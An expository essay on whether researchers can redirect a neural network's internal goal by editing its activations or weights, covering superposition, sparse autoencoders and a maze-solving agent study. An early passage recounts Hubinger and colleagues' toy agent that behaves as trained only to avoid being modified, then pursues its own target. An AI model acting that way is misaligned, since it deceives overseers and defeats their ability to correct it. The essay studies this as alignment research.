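The distinction between pointer and content no longer holds if one direction serves as both. Suppose that a network uses direction *v* to record that there is a hospital nearby, and its search prefers plans that lead to high activation along *v*. Strengthening *v* makes the network represent hospitals that do not exist. Removing *v* stops it from pursuing hospitals, but also from recognising them. Both edits damage the network's knowledge, so neither meets the minimum condition. Leaving *v* alone and changing the weights through which the search reads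 it would be better. That works only if the rest of the network reads *v* through other weights, which training does not guarantee.

A network can also know about something without pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which training rewards an agent for going to corner A of a grid, but the agent's target is corner B. The agent has two runs in training and three more after training ends. If it goes to B in training, it will be modified to seek A from then on, so its best strategy is to go to A twice and then to B three times. The agent needs an accurate concept of what its designers reward in order to avoid modification. Researchers who found this concept might easily mistake it for the target, especially if they had seen the agent only in training. To find out whether it is the target, they would have to change what the search evaluates plans against and see whether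 the plans change.

### An evaluation built into the weights

The old scoring code in Stockfish adds up terms and contains no pointer to the concept of winning. A network could similarly use weights to turn features of a predicted outcome into a score. Retargeting it would mean editing those weights. Researchers have looked for goal-specific weights in agents trained on Craftax, a survival game.

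One reason to expect evaluations like this, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that they save computation at run time. A child whose only target was to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain takes much less computation. Training is therefore likely to produce a collection of stand-ins for what it rewarded, and an edit would have to deal with all of them.

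It is also difficult to tell from the numbers what a system is aiming for. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, apply the linguists' distinction between the form of an expression and its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the rewards are the form, and the meaning is the order in which they rank ways of behaving. Different rewards can mean the same thing. Doubling them all changes nothing about the ranking, and neither does adding a shaping term of the following kind:

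r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here r is the original reward for a move from state s to state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any bounded function of the state, such as one that increases towards the station. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's behaviour does not affect this remaining term, so the best behaviour does not change.

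This means an edit may not have to find every part of the old target. Suppose someone replaces a reward for reaching the station with one for reaching the hospital, but overlooks a shaping term that increases towards the station. Going to the hospital is still the best behaviour in the long run. But a search that extends only a few moves ahead may never reach the hospital's reward, and will then drift towards the station, much as A* did with the old table.

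Removing only part of the shaping term can be worse than leaving the whole term in. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. If she doesn't also penalize herself for slowing down, her best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly. An edit that removed the penalty from a network but left the reward could create the same loop.

### A preference with no separate target

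Some systems may have no component that represents a destination. A route-finder could consist entirely of rules such as "turn left at the church" that together lead to the station from anywhere in town. Someone watching it could reasonably describe the station as its target, but it would contain no number or pointer to change. Redirecting it to the hospital would require rewriting the rules at many of the junctions. The kernels (small grids of weights) of a network trained on Sokoban may imply preferences in this way.

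Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use to distinguish goals from habits. The psychologists train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old location after very little further training, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, it may simply have a habit. Researchers could test a network the same way. Quick adaptation would suggest that the network has a target they could change, but they still wouldn't know where to change it.

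Blending what a system made of rules does in different situations can fail to retarget it. Abel and Ho illustrate this with another rat, which knows the best path to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best path by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two paths may take it straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a path. Adding two tendencies in a network may therefore give a different result from giving its search a combined target.

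People may have a retargetable search without having a separate target for it. One reader of Wentworth's plans thought that, after perhaps a century of further research, someone might be able to edit a person to work on a maths problem for ten minutes. The reader doubted that an edit could make a strange new ambition last a lifetime, because the person's habits, drives and principles would soon take over again, and replacing all of those would be about as hard as writing a new mind. This fits Wentworth's example of Benito, who could take on almost any task at work, even though his reasons for doing the job may have been spread throughout his mind. If AI systems are similar, the minimum condition will hold for short tasks but not for the targets that matter most to alignment. But this is an argument by analogy with humans, and a network trained differently might store its long-term target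 somewhere much easier to edit.

### Writing the new target in the network's concepts

Researchers who know what to edit in a network still need a new target to put there. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* calls the set of concepts with which a system represents the world its ontology. Ontology identification is the problem of finding out what a network's concepts are, and ontology mismatch is the problem of translating human concepts and values into them. The post also expresses doubt that networks have ontologies at all, because it finds no compelling argument that training should produce them. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth says that the human side of the translation needs work too. If researchers label a network's concept "what the user intends", they need to check that it matches what people mean by those words, and he would prefer a mathematical description to an English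 one.

Sometimes the network's format cannot express the target. For example, a driver might pass two roundabouts on every trip, and a designer might want the driver to turn the same way at both. The search might score each turn separately, with r₁ for the first turn and r₂ for the second, and add the scores. Turning left twice must score higher than turning left and then right, so r₂(left) must be greater than r₂(right). But turning right twice must score higher than turning right and then left, so r₂(right) must also be greater than r₂(left), and no numbers satisfy both conditions.

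In 2021, Abel, Ho and several colleagues proved that no reward that depends only on the current state can express certain preferences. A network could still express a preference that depends on the driver's first turn if its representation of the current state included that turn. If the network doesn't record the turn, changing the scores will not be enough.

A network may also have a concept that is only roughly right. Wentworth argues that this need not matter. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and V(x) the value according to the network's concept, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the search chooses the outcome *y* with the highest V, and *z* is the outcome that is really best, then

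U(*y*) ≥ V(*y*) − ε ≥ V(*z*) − ε ≥ U(*z*) − 2ε.

The search loses at most 2ε by relying on the approximate concept. But the proof assumes that the error is small for every outcome the search could choose, including those nobody has thought of. Wentworth's example of an approximation that fails is a Soviet factory that is judged by the number of nails it makes, and so produces huge numbers of tacks that are useless as nails. The number of nails may be a fair measure of an ordinary factory's work, but not of the work of a factory that tries to maximise that number.

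Wentworth thinks people can find definitions that withstand this pressure, and gives an example from information theory. Engineers who want to stop a device leaking secrets by radio might ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the secrets, but an adversary could still recover them from more complicated statistical patterns. If the signal has zero mutual information with the secrets, there is no pattern to exploit. However, nobody has a comparable definition of what a user intends.

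### Whether networks learn the concepts that designers need

Training makes a network's concepts only as precise as its task requires. One objection to retargeting, the pointer resolution problem, is that these concepts may not be precise enough. The Alignment Forum post that introduced the problem gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. He cares about something real, perhaps whether animals can suffer, but has a poor concept for it. As he learns more, he might replace the question about souls with one about suffering, or decide that nothing has a soul and eat whatever he likes.

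A search pointed at a vague concept could run into the same problem. It might behave well until the network learns finer distinctions, and then several more precise concepts could each be a reasonable successor. Even designers who know exactly what they want can't avoid this by editing the pointer, because they can only choose among concepts the network already has. The post suggests retargeting at every step of training, so that the network keeps refining the concept its search uses. This might help, but the designers would need a good specification to train on, and they would again depend partly on training to give the network the right target.

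The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds will share many concepts, offers a more optimistic answer. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, the hypothesis also includes the claim that, for most systems, a summary much smaller than a full description contains all the information that matters far away, and that such summaries are the concepts humans use. If the hypothesis is true, a network's concepts should often survive further learning. For instance, people had a useful concept of water long before they knew about H₂O, and they kept using it after the discovery.

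Others dispute that such different minds would converge. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis. Studies have also found striking similarities between artificial networks and brains, and some researchers have proposed that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) challenges this related claim. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of organism experiences it. Similarities between today's networks are weak evidence of universal concepts, because most of these networks learn from similar data, which humans produced with human senses and instruments.

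The most important objection for retargeting concerns values. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* replied that love and humour may not be natural concepts for an AI, and doubted that an AI with such concepts would extend them to new situations as humans would. What people come to value as they learn and reflect seems to depend on how human minds work, so a search pointed at an AI's concept of love might eventually pursue something that humans would not recognise as love. The reader preferred an indirect target called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI would probably have to learn this concept from humans.

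Even if this objection is right, an AI could still have good concepts of human values. A language model has to predict what people write about love and jokes, and it can learn a great deal about both without loving anyone or finding anything funny. But predicting human writing tests those concepts mainly in situations that people have written about, while Wentworth's 2ε argument requires them to be accurate in every situation that a powerful search might bring about. His best example of a natural abstraction, the box of gas, gives little reassurance. Simple physical laws wipe out everything about the gas except a few quantities, and no one has found similar laws for human values.

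Wentworth's main progress since 2023 has been on what he calls natural latents, which involve information that many separate parts of a system each contain. For example, many small portions of a gas each reveal roughly the same energy per particle. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he writes that this work explains a lot about what information needs to be passed around but much less about how to represent it. A researcher could therefore know that a network must have a concept of the hospital and still not know which activations to change.

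## How superposition affects finding and changing a target

The edit to four neurons in the previous section did not change the door reading because the two directions were perpendicular. But four neurons can have at most four mutually perpendicular directions, so if the layer represents a fifth feature, at least two directions must overlap. How much the overlap affects an edit depends on how many directions there are, how much they overlap, and how the rest of the network uses them.

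### How an edit changes other readings

Write a layer's activations as a sum over features,

x = Σ aᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is a direction of length 1 and aᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. If the network reads feature j by taking the dot product of x with fⱼ, it gets

fⱼ·x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fⱼ·fᵢ),

where the sum now covers every feature except j. The network needs only aⱼ. The rest is interference, or cross-talk, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call it in their survey of the subject. An edit that raises the target's strength by Δ adds Δfₜ to the activations, where fₜ is the target's direction, so it changes the reading of feature j by

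Δ(fⱼ·fₜ).

The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents a station, a hospital and a door by the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. Each pair has a dot product of −½, so raising one feature by Δ lowers each of the other two readings by Δ/2. If only the station is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, an operation in most networks that replaces negative numbers with 0, removes this interference and leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

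This works less well when several features are active. Suppose the station is the current target, the network has also detected a door, and both have strength 1. If someone tries to redirect the network by adding the hospital's direction but forgets to remove the station's, the three directions sum to zero. The activations become (0, 0), the same as if no features were active, so the door is lost along with both targets. If the hospital's direction replaces the station's instead, the readout is ½ for the hospital, 0 for the station after the ReLU, and still ½ for the door, as it was before the edit.

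*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red has the same point as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so nothing that reads this layer could distinguish them. But if no colour contains more than two of the three components, every colour has its own point. A restriction like this works as long as the network's inputs satisfy it, and an edit can violate it.

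### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

Directions get in each other's way much less when there are many dimensions. Two random directions in m dimensions have a dot product that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. Take a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features in random directions, and raise the target by Δ = 5. A typical unwanted change to another reading is

5/√1,000 ≈ 0.16,

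and the norm of all 9,999 unwanted changes, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, is about

5 × √(9,999/1,000) ≈ 16.

By this measure, the edit changes other features three times as much as the target. A better arrangement of the directions would hardly help. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps between d directions in m dimensions must add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. With these numbers, they average at least 9 per feature, so the typical norm is at least 5 × √9 = 15.

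However, the unwanted change to most features is small. Suppose the network filters out readings below 0.5 by adding a negative bias (a fixed number) before the ReLU. An inactive feature then gets through only if the edit raises its reading by more than 0.5, or about 3.2 standard deviations. The chance of that is roughly 0.08%, so about 8 of the 9,999 features get through. About 8 others fall by more than 0.5, which matters only if they were active.

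The count of 8 is a better guide to the damage than the norm of 16, but it relies on the generous assumptions that the directions are random and independent, the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction, the same threshold works for every feature, and nothing else is active during the edit. If 20 other features are active with strength 1, their interference alone pushes about 2 inactive features over the threshold. The edit then raises that number to about 92, because the interference had already moved many readings closer to the threshold.

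Correlated features make this interference worse. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks in which features that often occur together have similar directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. If "clinic" has a dot product of 0.3 with "hospital", the edit raises the "clinic" reading by 1.5, three times the threshold. A false "clinic" reading is also more likely to affect what the network does than a brief, weak reading of an unrelated feature such as "Portuguese".

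Errors can also grow from layer to layer, because any feature that wrongly gets through becomes an input to the next calculation and adds interference of its own. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey covers, designed a network that prevents this growth by alternating between layers that compute and layers that round the activations back to a clean encoding. However, training may not find weights that do this.

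Researchers can reduce the damage if they know which features matter most. Suppose there are 100 of them. An edit perpendicular to all 100 directions leaves those features' readings unchanged. It can still raise the target by 5 if its length increases from 5 to about 5.3, but it then pushes about 13 other features over the threshold instead of about 8. This is a good trade, provided the researchers have measured the 100 directions accurately.

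### Why training makes features share space

The best-known demonstration that networks learn to do this is now four years old. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths *a* into fewer dimensions and recover it:

*â* = ReLU(WᵀW*a* + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of biases. Each feature's strength was 0 with some fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were absent. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with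 their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why superposition works better when features are rarely on. Two independent features, a₁ and a₂, are each 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) otherwise, and both are stored in a single number, h = a₁ − a₂. Applying a ReLU to h recovers the first feature, and applying one to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both are read as off. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of p, so sharing the number is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on 1% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

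Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved error bounds that support some of the findings, though these bounds are also for simple networks.

Whether a target shares dimensions with other features affects how to retarget the network. Suppose a network sometimes pursues the station and sometimes the hospital, but never both at once. Training can then give the two targets opposite directions without interference. If a researcher adds the hospital's direction at the same strength as the station's, the two cancel and the network wanders. The researcher might conclude that the network can't pursue hospitals, when in fact the edit needed to be twice as large.

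By contrast, a feature that is important and nearly always active tends to get its own dimension in the toy models. If the network stores the target's position as two coordinates that it uses at every step, those coordinates could be almost free of interference, even in a layer where thousands of rarer features overlap.

### Computing with shared neurons

A search also has to use its target. A plan succeeds if it ends at the hospital *and* the hospital is the target, so even a simple check for arrival needs a logical AND for each possible destination. A network can compute many ANDs with few neurons. In one of Hänni and colleagues' constructions, each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and fires only when at least two of them are active. The next layer computes whether two particular inputs are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Each AND is therefore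 spread over many neurons that also contribute to other ANDs. Silencing one neuron would barely affect the check for the hospital, while rewriting all the neurons involved would disturb the checks for other places.

Computing takes more room than storing. If only a few features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute only on the order of m²/log m outputs if it must be able to handle any task in certain families of ANDs. A network built for one task in such a family may need much less room.

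It is less clear whether training finds such shared computations. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and took its low error as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without mixing. When they trained on squared error, the network computed the ReLU for only half the features. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network learned to share neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features.

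They also moved one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons that encoded another, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This network had one layer and did no searching, but the result is encouraging for retargeting because the swap worked cleanly even though features shared neurons heavily, once the researchers had worked out which neurons encoded which features.

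Editing weights raises a similar problem, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If features overlap in two layers, the connections between them overlap too. A researcher who calculates how "target is the hospital" in one layer affects "turn left" in the next will find both connections that the network relies on and accidental ones caused by the overlap. In the note's more realistic toy model, the two kinds have similar sizes, so ignoring small connections doesn't separate them. Removing each connection and checking whether performance drops would separate them, but n features have n² connections, which is far too many to test in a large model. When Olah and colleagues trained two simple networks from different random starting points, only the useful connections matched. They stress that these results are very preliminary.

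Overlap can also make an edit appear to work when it hasn't changed the target. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in a toy model, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen disturbances. Such a disturbance pushes many overlapping features slightly, so that their interference adds up in a single reading. If researchers search automatically for any small edit that makes a network drive to the hospital, they might find a disturbance of this kind. It could produce the right turns on the test routes while leaving the target unchanged.

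### Recovering the directions from activations

The calculations so far assume that researchers know the feature directions, but even then they must work out how strong each feature is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied this problem for features that are either on or off, using the same formula as the toy models. With n features in d dimensions, if the directions are well spread and the active features are a random selection, the formula very probably identifies all the active features as long as their number is at most of order d/log n. Guaranteeing success for every possible selection lowers the limit to order √d, even when the directions are very evenly spread. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, these limits are about 109 and 32, ignoring constant factors. The lower limit is the safer guide for retargeting, because an edit can produce combinations of features that never occurred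 in training.

Linear probes can also miss a target that the network may still be able to recover. In the example where two features share the number h = a₁ − a₂, a linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

In a trained network, the directions themselves are unknown. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as

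*x̂* = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

The directions dᵢ and the bias b are the same for every input, while the strengths zᵢ, called latents, vary. Training reduces the error in *x̂* and usually also penalises active latents, in the hope that each dᵢ will match one of the network's own features.

Theory gives this hope some support under restrictive assumptions. For example, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that the true features are independent and equally likely to be active, which is unlikely to hold for features representing hospitals and clinics. Shi and colleagues report that the best possible autoencoder, where researchers have been able to calculate it, recovers the true features only if they are sparse enough to meet strict conditions.

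An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that the directions are right. The survey cites autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Another problem is absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for hospitals might not activate on text about a children's hospital, so an edit to that latent would miss the case. Changes to training can reduce absorption. One design lowered a measure of it from 0.49 to 0.05 on a test involving the first letters of words.

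Even a correct direction may be useless for editing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that match a true feature's direction but have no causal effect, partly because some features are stored in opposite directions. Researchers usually ignore the sign when they compare directions, so a latent that points opposite to the feature counts as a match. But these latents can't be negative, so such a latent would stay at 0 whenever the feature was present.

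Researchers can change one target without a complete list of features. They can run the network with the hospital as its target and then with other targets, average the activations in each case, and use the difference as a direction for "hospital". Makelov and colleagues (2025) built directions this way for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Shi and colleagues recount that changing two of these components had much the same effect as copying in the activations from a different sentence. The method needs examples in which the property takes different values. It can also mix in whatever accompanies the property, so if hospital trips usually start with an ambulance, some of "ambulance" will end up in the direction for "hospital".

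### Dense, curved and missing features

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that features are rarely active, but some features are active much of the time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that respond to more than a tenth of the tokens (words and word fragments) in a text. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few such latents, so the original ones apparently reflected something in the model. Many of the original latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line.

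Some of these latents seemed to change meaning between texts. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the activations towards one member of a pair and asked a language model which member the resulting text fitted better. For the eleven pairs where steering switched the topic most often, the model rated at most about 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but between 53% and 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may still represent some general property that people have trouble naming.

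A network could similarly represent its target with a direction that means "whatever we are heading for", like the route-finder's memory cell. Researchers who searched for a hospital feature would overlook it, and an edit recorded on one trip might fail on the next, as it might with a goal code that depends on the agent's state.

Features can also follow a curve. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that the open language model Llama-3.1 8B represents the days of the week roughly as a circle. When the researchers moved the activations around the circle from Monday to Friday, the model's answers passed through the days in order. Moving the activations in a straight line instead made the model assign some probability to words that weren't days.

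If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51° apart. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activations are only 0.22 from the centre, far from those for any day. Adding the step from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday's activations does not give Friday's. The result is 1.8 from the centre, and its angle has moved back towards Wednesday. So a step that means "one day later" in one part of the circle means something else in another, and the same could be true of a step that moves a target one square to the right. Copying in the complete representation of the new target avoids this problem. Researchers disagree about whether such circles are single features, since overlapping one-dimensional features can also produce them.

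Finally, the target may be missing from the dictionary, the autoencoder's set of directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in those activations, and the researchers call their set of features incomplete. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

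A larger dictionary might still miss the target, because an autoencoder trained to rebuild activations concentrates on whatever varies most. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 latents for the area around a single direction that varied a lot but barely affected the output. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the model's output used only two latents there. By the same logic, a direction that strongly affects behaviour could get no latent if it hardly varied.

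### A target that never changes

The extreme case is a target that is the same on every input. What follows about it is an inference from the equations above, not an experimental result. If the target's strength is always c, the activations are

x = cfₜ + Σ aᵢfᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other features. The term cfₜ never changes, and neither does the autoencoder's bias b, so b can absorb it. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations perfectly well without a latent for the target. It even has a reason to do this, because a latent that is always active incurs the penalty on every input and the bias incurs none. Afterwards b contains the target's contribution added to everything else that is constant, and nothing in the data shows how to separate them. Researchers can't train a linear probe either, as they have no examples without the target.

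The network itself may have done the same thing. A neuron in the next layer with weights *w* and bias β computes *w·x* + β. The part *w*·(cfₜ) + β is constant, so training could put all of it into β and never represent the target in the activations. The biases in Elhage and colleagues' toy models similarly supply the average value of any feature that the network has not stored. For a feature that never changes, the average is always right, so a separate direction would not help.

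This hides only part of the target. If an agent always heads for the door, the door's position still changes from maze to maze, and researchers can look for it in the usual ways. The agent's preference for doors over, for example, keys never changes. Editing the position in the network would send the agent to another square, but making it seek keys requires changing that constant preference, which researchers can't find from the data. They would face the same difficulty with an AI system that had learned a single overall target in training.

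Researchers could create the missing variation by training a second system on a different target and comparing the two. If both start from the same weights and training changes only the target, the difference between their average activations on the same inputs is the new target's contribution minus the old one's. Experiments on language models suggest this can work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after finetuning (further training) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Adding a scaled-up version of this average to the activations made the models write text like their finetuning data. For example, one model that had acquired a preference for cats from finetuning on sequences of numbers included a "cozy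 cat coffee" in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

An AI agent also used the results to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. It identified the broad objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The suggested explanation is that all the finetuning examples shared some concept, which training turned into a constant bias. Removing the bias made the models worse on their finetuning data and better on unrelated text.

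These traces came from subjects and preferences, and nobody had shown that a search was using them as its target. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data also removed most of the bias, so broad training may leave a much fainter trace. Two agents that start from different random weights may also use different directions for the same features, in which case subtracting one's activations from the other's would reveal very little. Still, a constant target is hard to find mainly because the data lack contrast, and researchers can sometimes add it.

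### When a clean edit becomes impossible

Superposition usually makes a clean edit impossible if "clean" means that no other reading changes at all. In the layer with 1,000 dimensions, the other 9,999 directions almost certainly span the whole space. An edit leaves a direction's reading unchanged only if it is perpendicular to that direction, and only an edit of zero is perpendicular to all of them. But an edit can be less precise if the network filters out small readings. It then only has to keep inactive features below the threshold and active ones close to their proper strengths.

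By that standard, most of the difficulties are matters of degree. With better measurements researchers can choose smaller edits and protect more features, follow a curve and fill some of the gaps in a dictionary. Overlap is also a matter of degree until it becomes complete. Suppose that the target's direction has a dot product of c with the direction of one feature that must not change. To raise the target by Δ without affecting that feature, the edit needs a length of

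Δ/√(1 − c²).

For Δ = 5, the size of the edit is 5.2 when c is 0.3, which is hardly more than before. When c is 0.99, it is about 35, large enough to push roughly a third of the inactive features in the example over the threshold. When c is 1, no edit to these activations can change one reading without changing the other.

An edit to a layer is also impossible if the intended result has the same activations there as something the network must treat differently, like the dark red and the salmon. More accurate directions would not help, because the layer has no separate point for the new state. Researchers may still be able to change the target in an earlier layer, before the two states merge, or in the weights that read it. A network can also keep copies of its target in several places, as one trained to solve mazes appears to do. Even a perfectly clean edit to one copy can then leave the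 others determining the network's behavior.

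## A maze-solving network whose goal was partly moved

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly succeeded in redirecting a trained agent by editing its activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Di Langosco et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained the network to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea behind the task to Hubinger, who suggested in 2019 training an agent to reach something that is always in roughly the same place, so that it might learn to seek the place instead.

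The network has 3.5 million weights. Most of its layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small grids of weights at every position in a picture. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, and staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

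In Hubinger and colleagues' example, seeking red things earned the same reward as seeking doors. Here, seeking the corner earned less reward than seeking the cheese, because the cheese could be on any free square in the region. Training taught the network to find cheese there, but it still tended to head towards the corner. Di Langosco et al. also trained a network with the cheese always in the corner square, and that network never detours to get cheese.

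### Predicting which goal the network pursues

Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether the network chose between the cheese and the corner at random. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out together and split at what the researchers call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

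The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back for testing. It used three features of each maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
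- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The team's first blog post on the results, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, compares two mazes. In one, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner. In the other, it won't detour two squares, because the cheese is further from the corner.

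An agent that planned efficient routes to the cheese would count steps and ignore straight-line distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. The regression suggests that straight-line distance also influences this network. The researchers are less sure of this than of the effect of steps, because the two distances are correlated. The study tests whether an agent's target can be edited, however the agent pursues it, and does not show that the network runs a search process.

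### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive at the cheese's location and mostly slightly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

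That shows these channels contain the cheese's location, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of all 11 channels into a run on the first, and let that run finish. They did this for 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's location, the 11% would be zero, so they must also carry other information that affects behaviour.

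Another test was less favourable. Here the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a clear difference only for the channels that track it. But replacing those channels changed behaviour more than replacing random ones even when the cheese had not moved. The researchers suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually strong influence on behaviour in general. They also note that large changes at a few important squares may not show up in an average. Both explanations are plausible, though the first would mean that the channels do more than track cheese.

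### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in that layer unchanged. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. The blog post's summary calls this "locally retargeting the search", in Wentworth's phrase. The edit did not always work, just as the original network does not always steer the mouse to the cheese.

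To measure how well the edit worked, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. If the direct route to a target square takes t steps, and the network gives probability pᵢ to the correct action at step i, then

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

P is the geometric mean of the probabilities. If each is 0.9, P is 0.9 however long the route is. If a four-step route has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, P is about 0.68. The mouse's chance of arriving can be lower than P on a long route, or higher if the mouse leaves the route and still arrives.

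The researchers targeted every reachable square in turn and averaged the results. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average probability of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with one activation in each set to +1.0, gave 0.695. If every step of a ten-step route had these probabilities, the mouse would walk the route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. The 11-channel edit did better even though it was smaller. Its eleven values of 1.0 have a combined length of √11 ≈ 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the single activation.

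Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking pathways they had not found. Moving the cheese in the picture changes everything the network computes from its position, including activations in channels that nobody recognised as tracking cheese.

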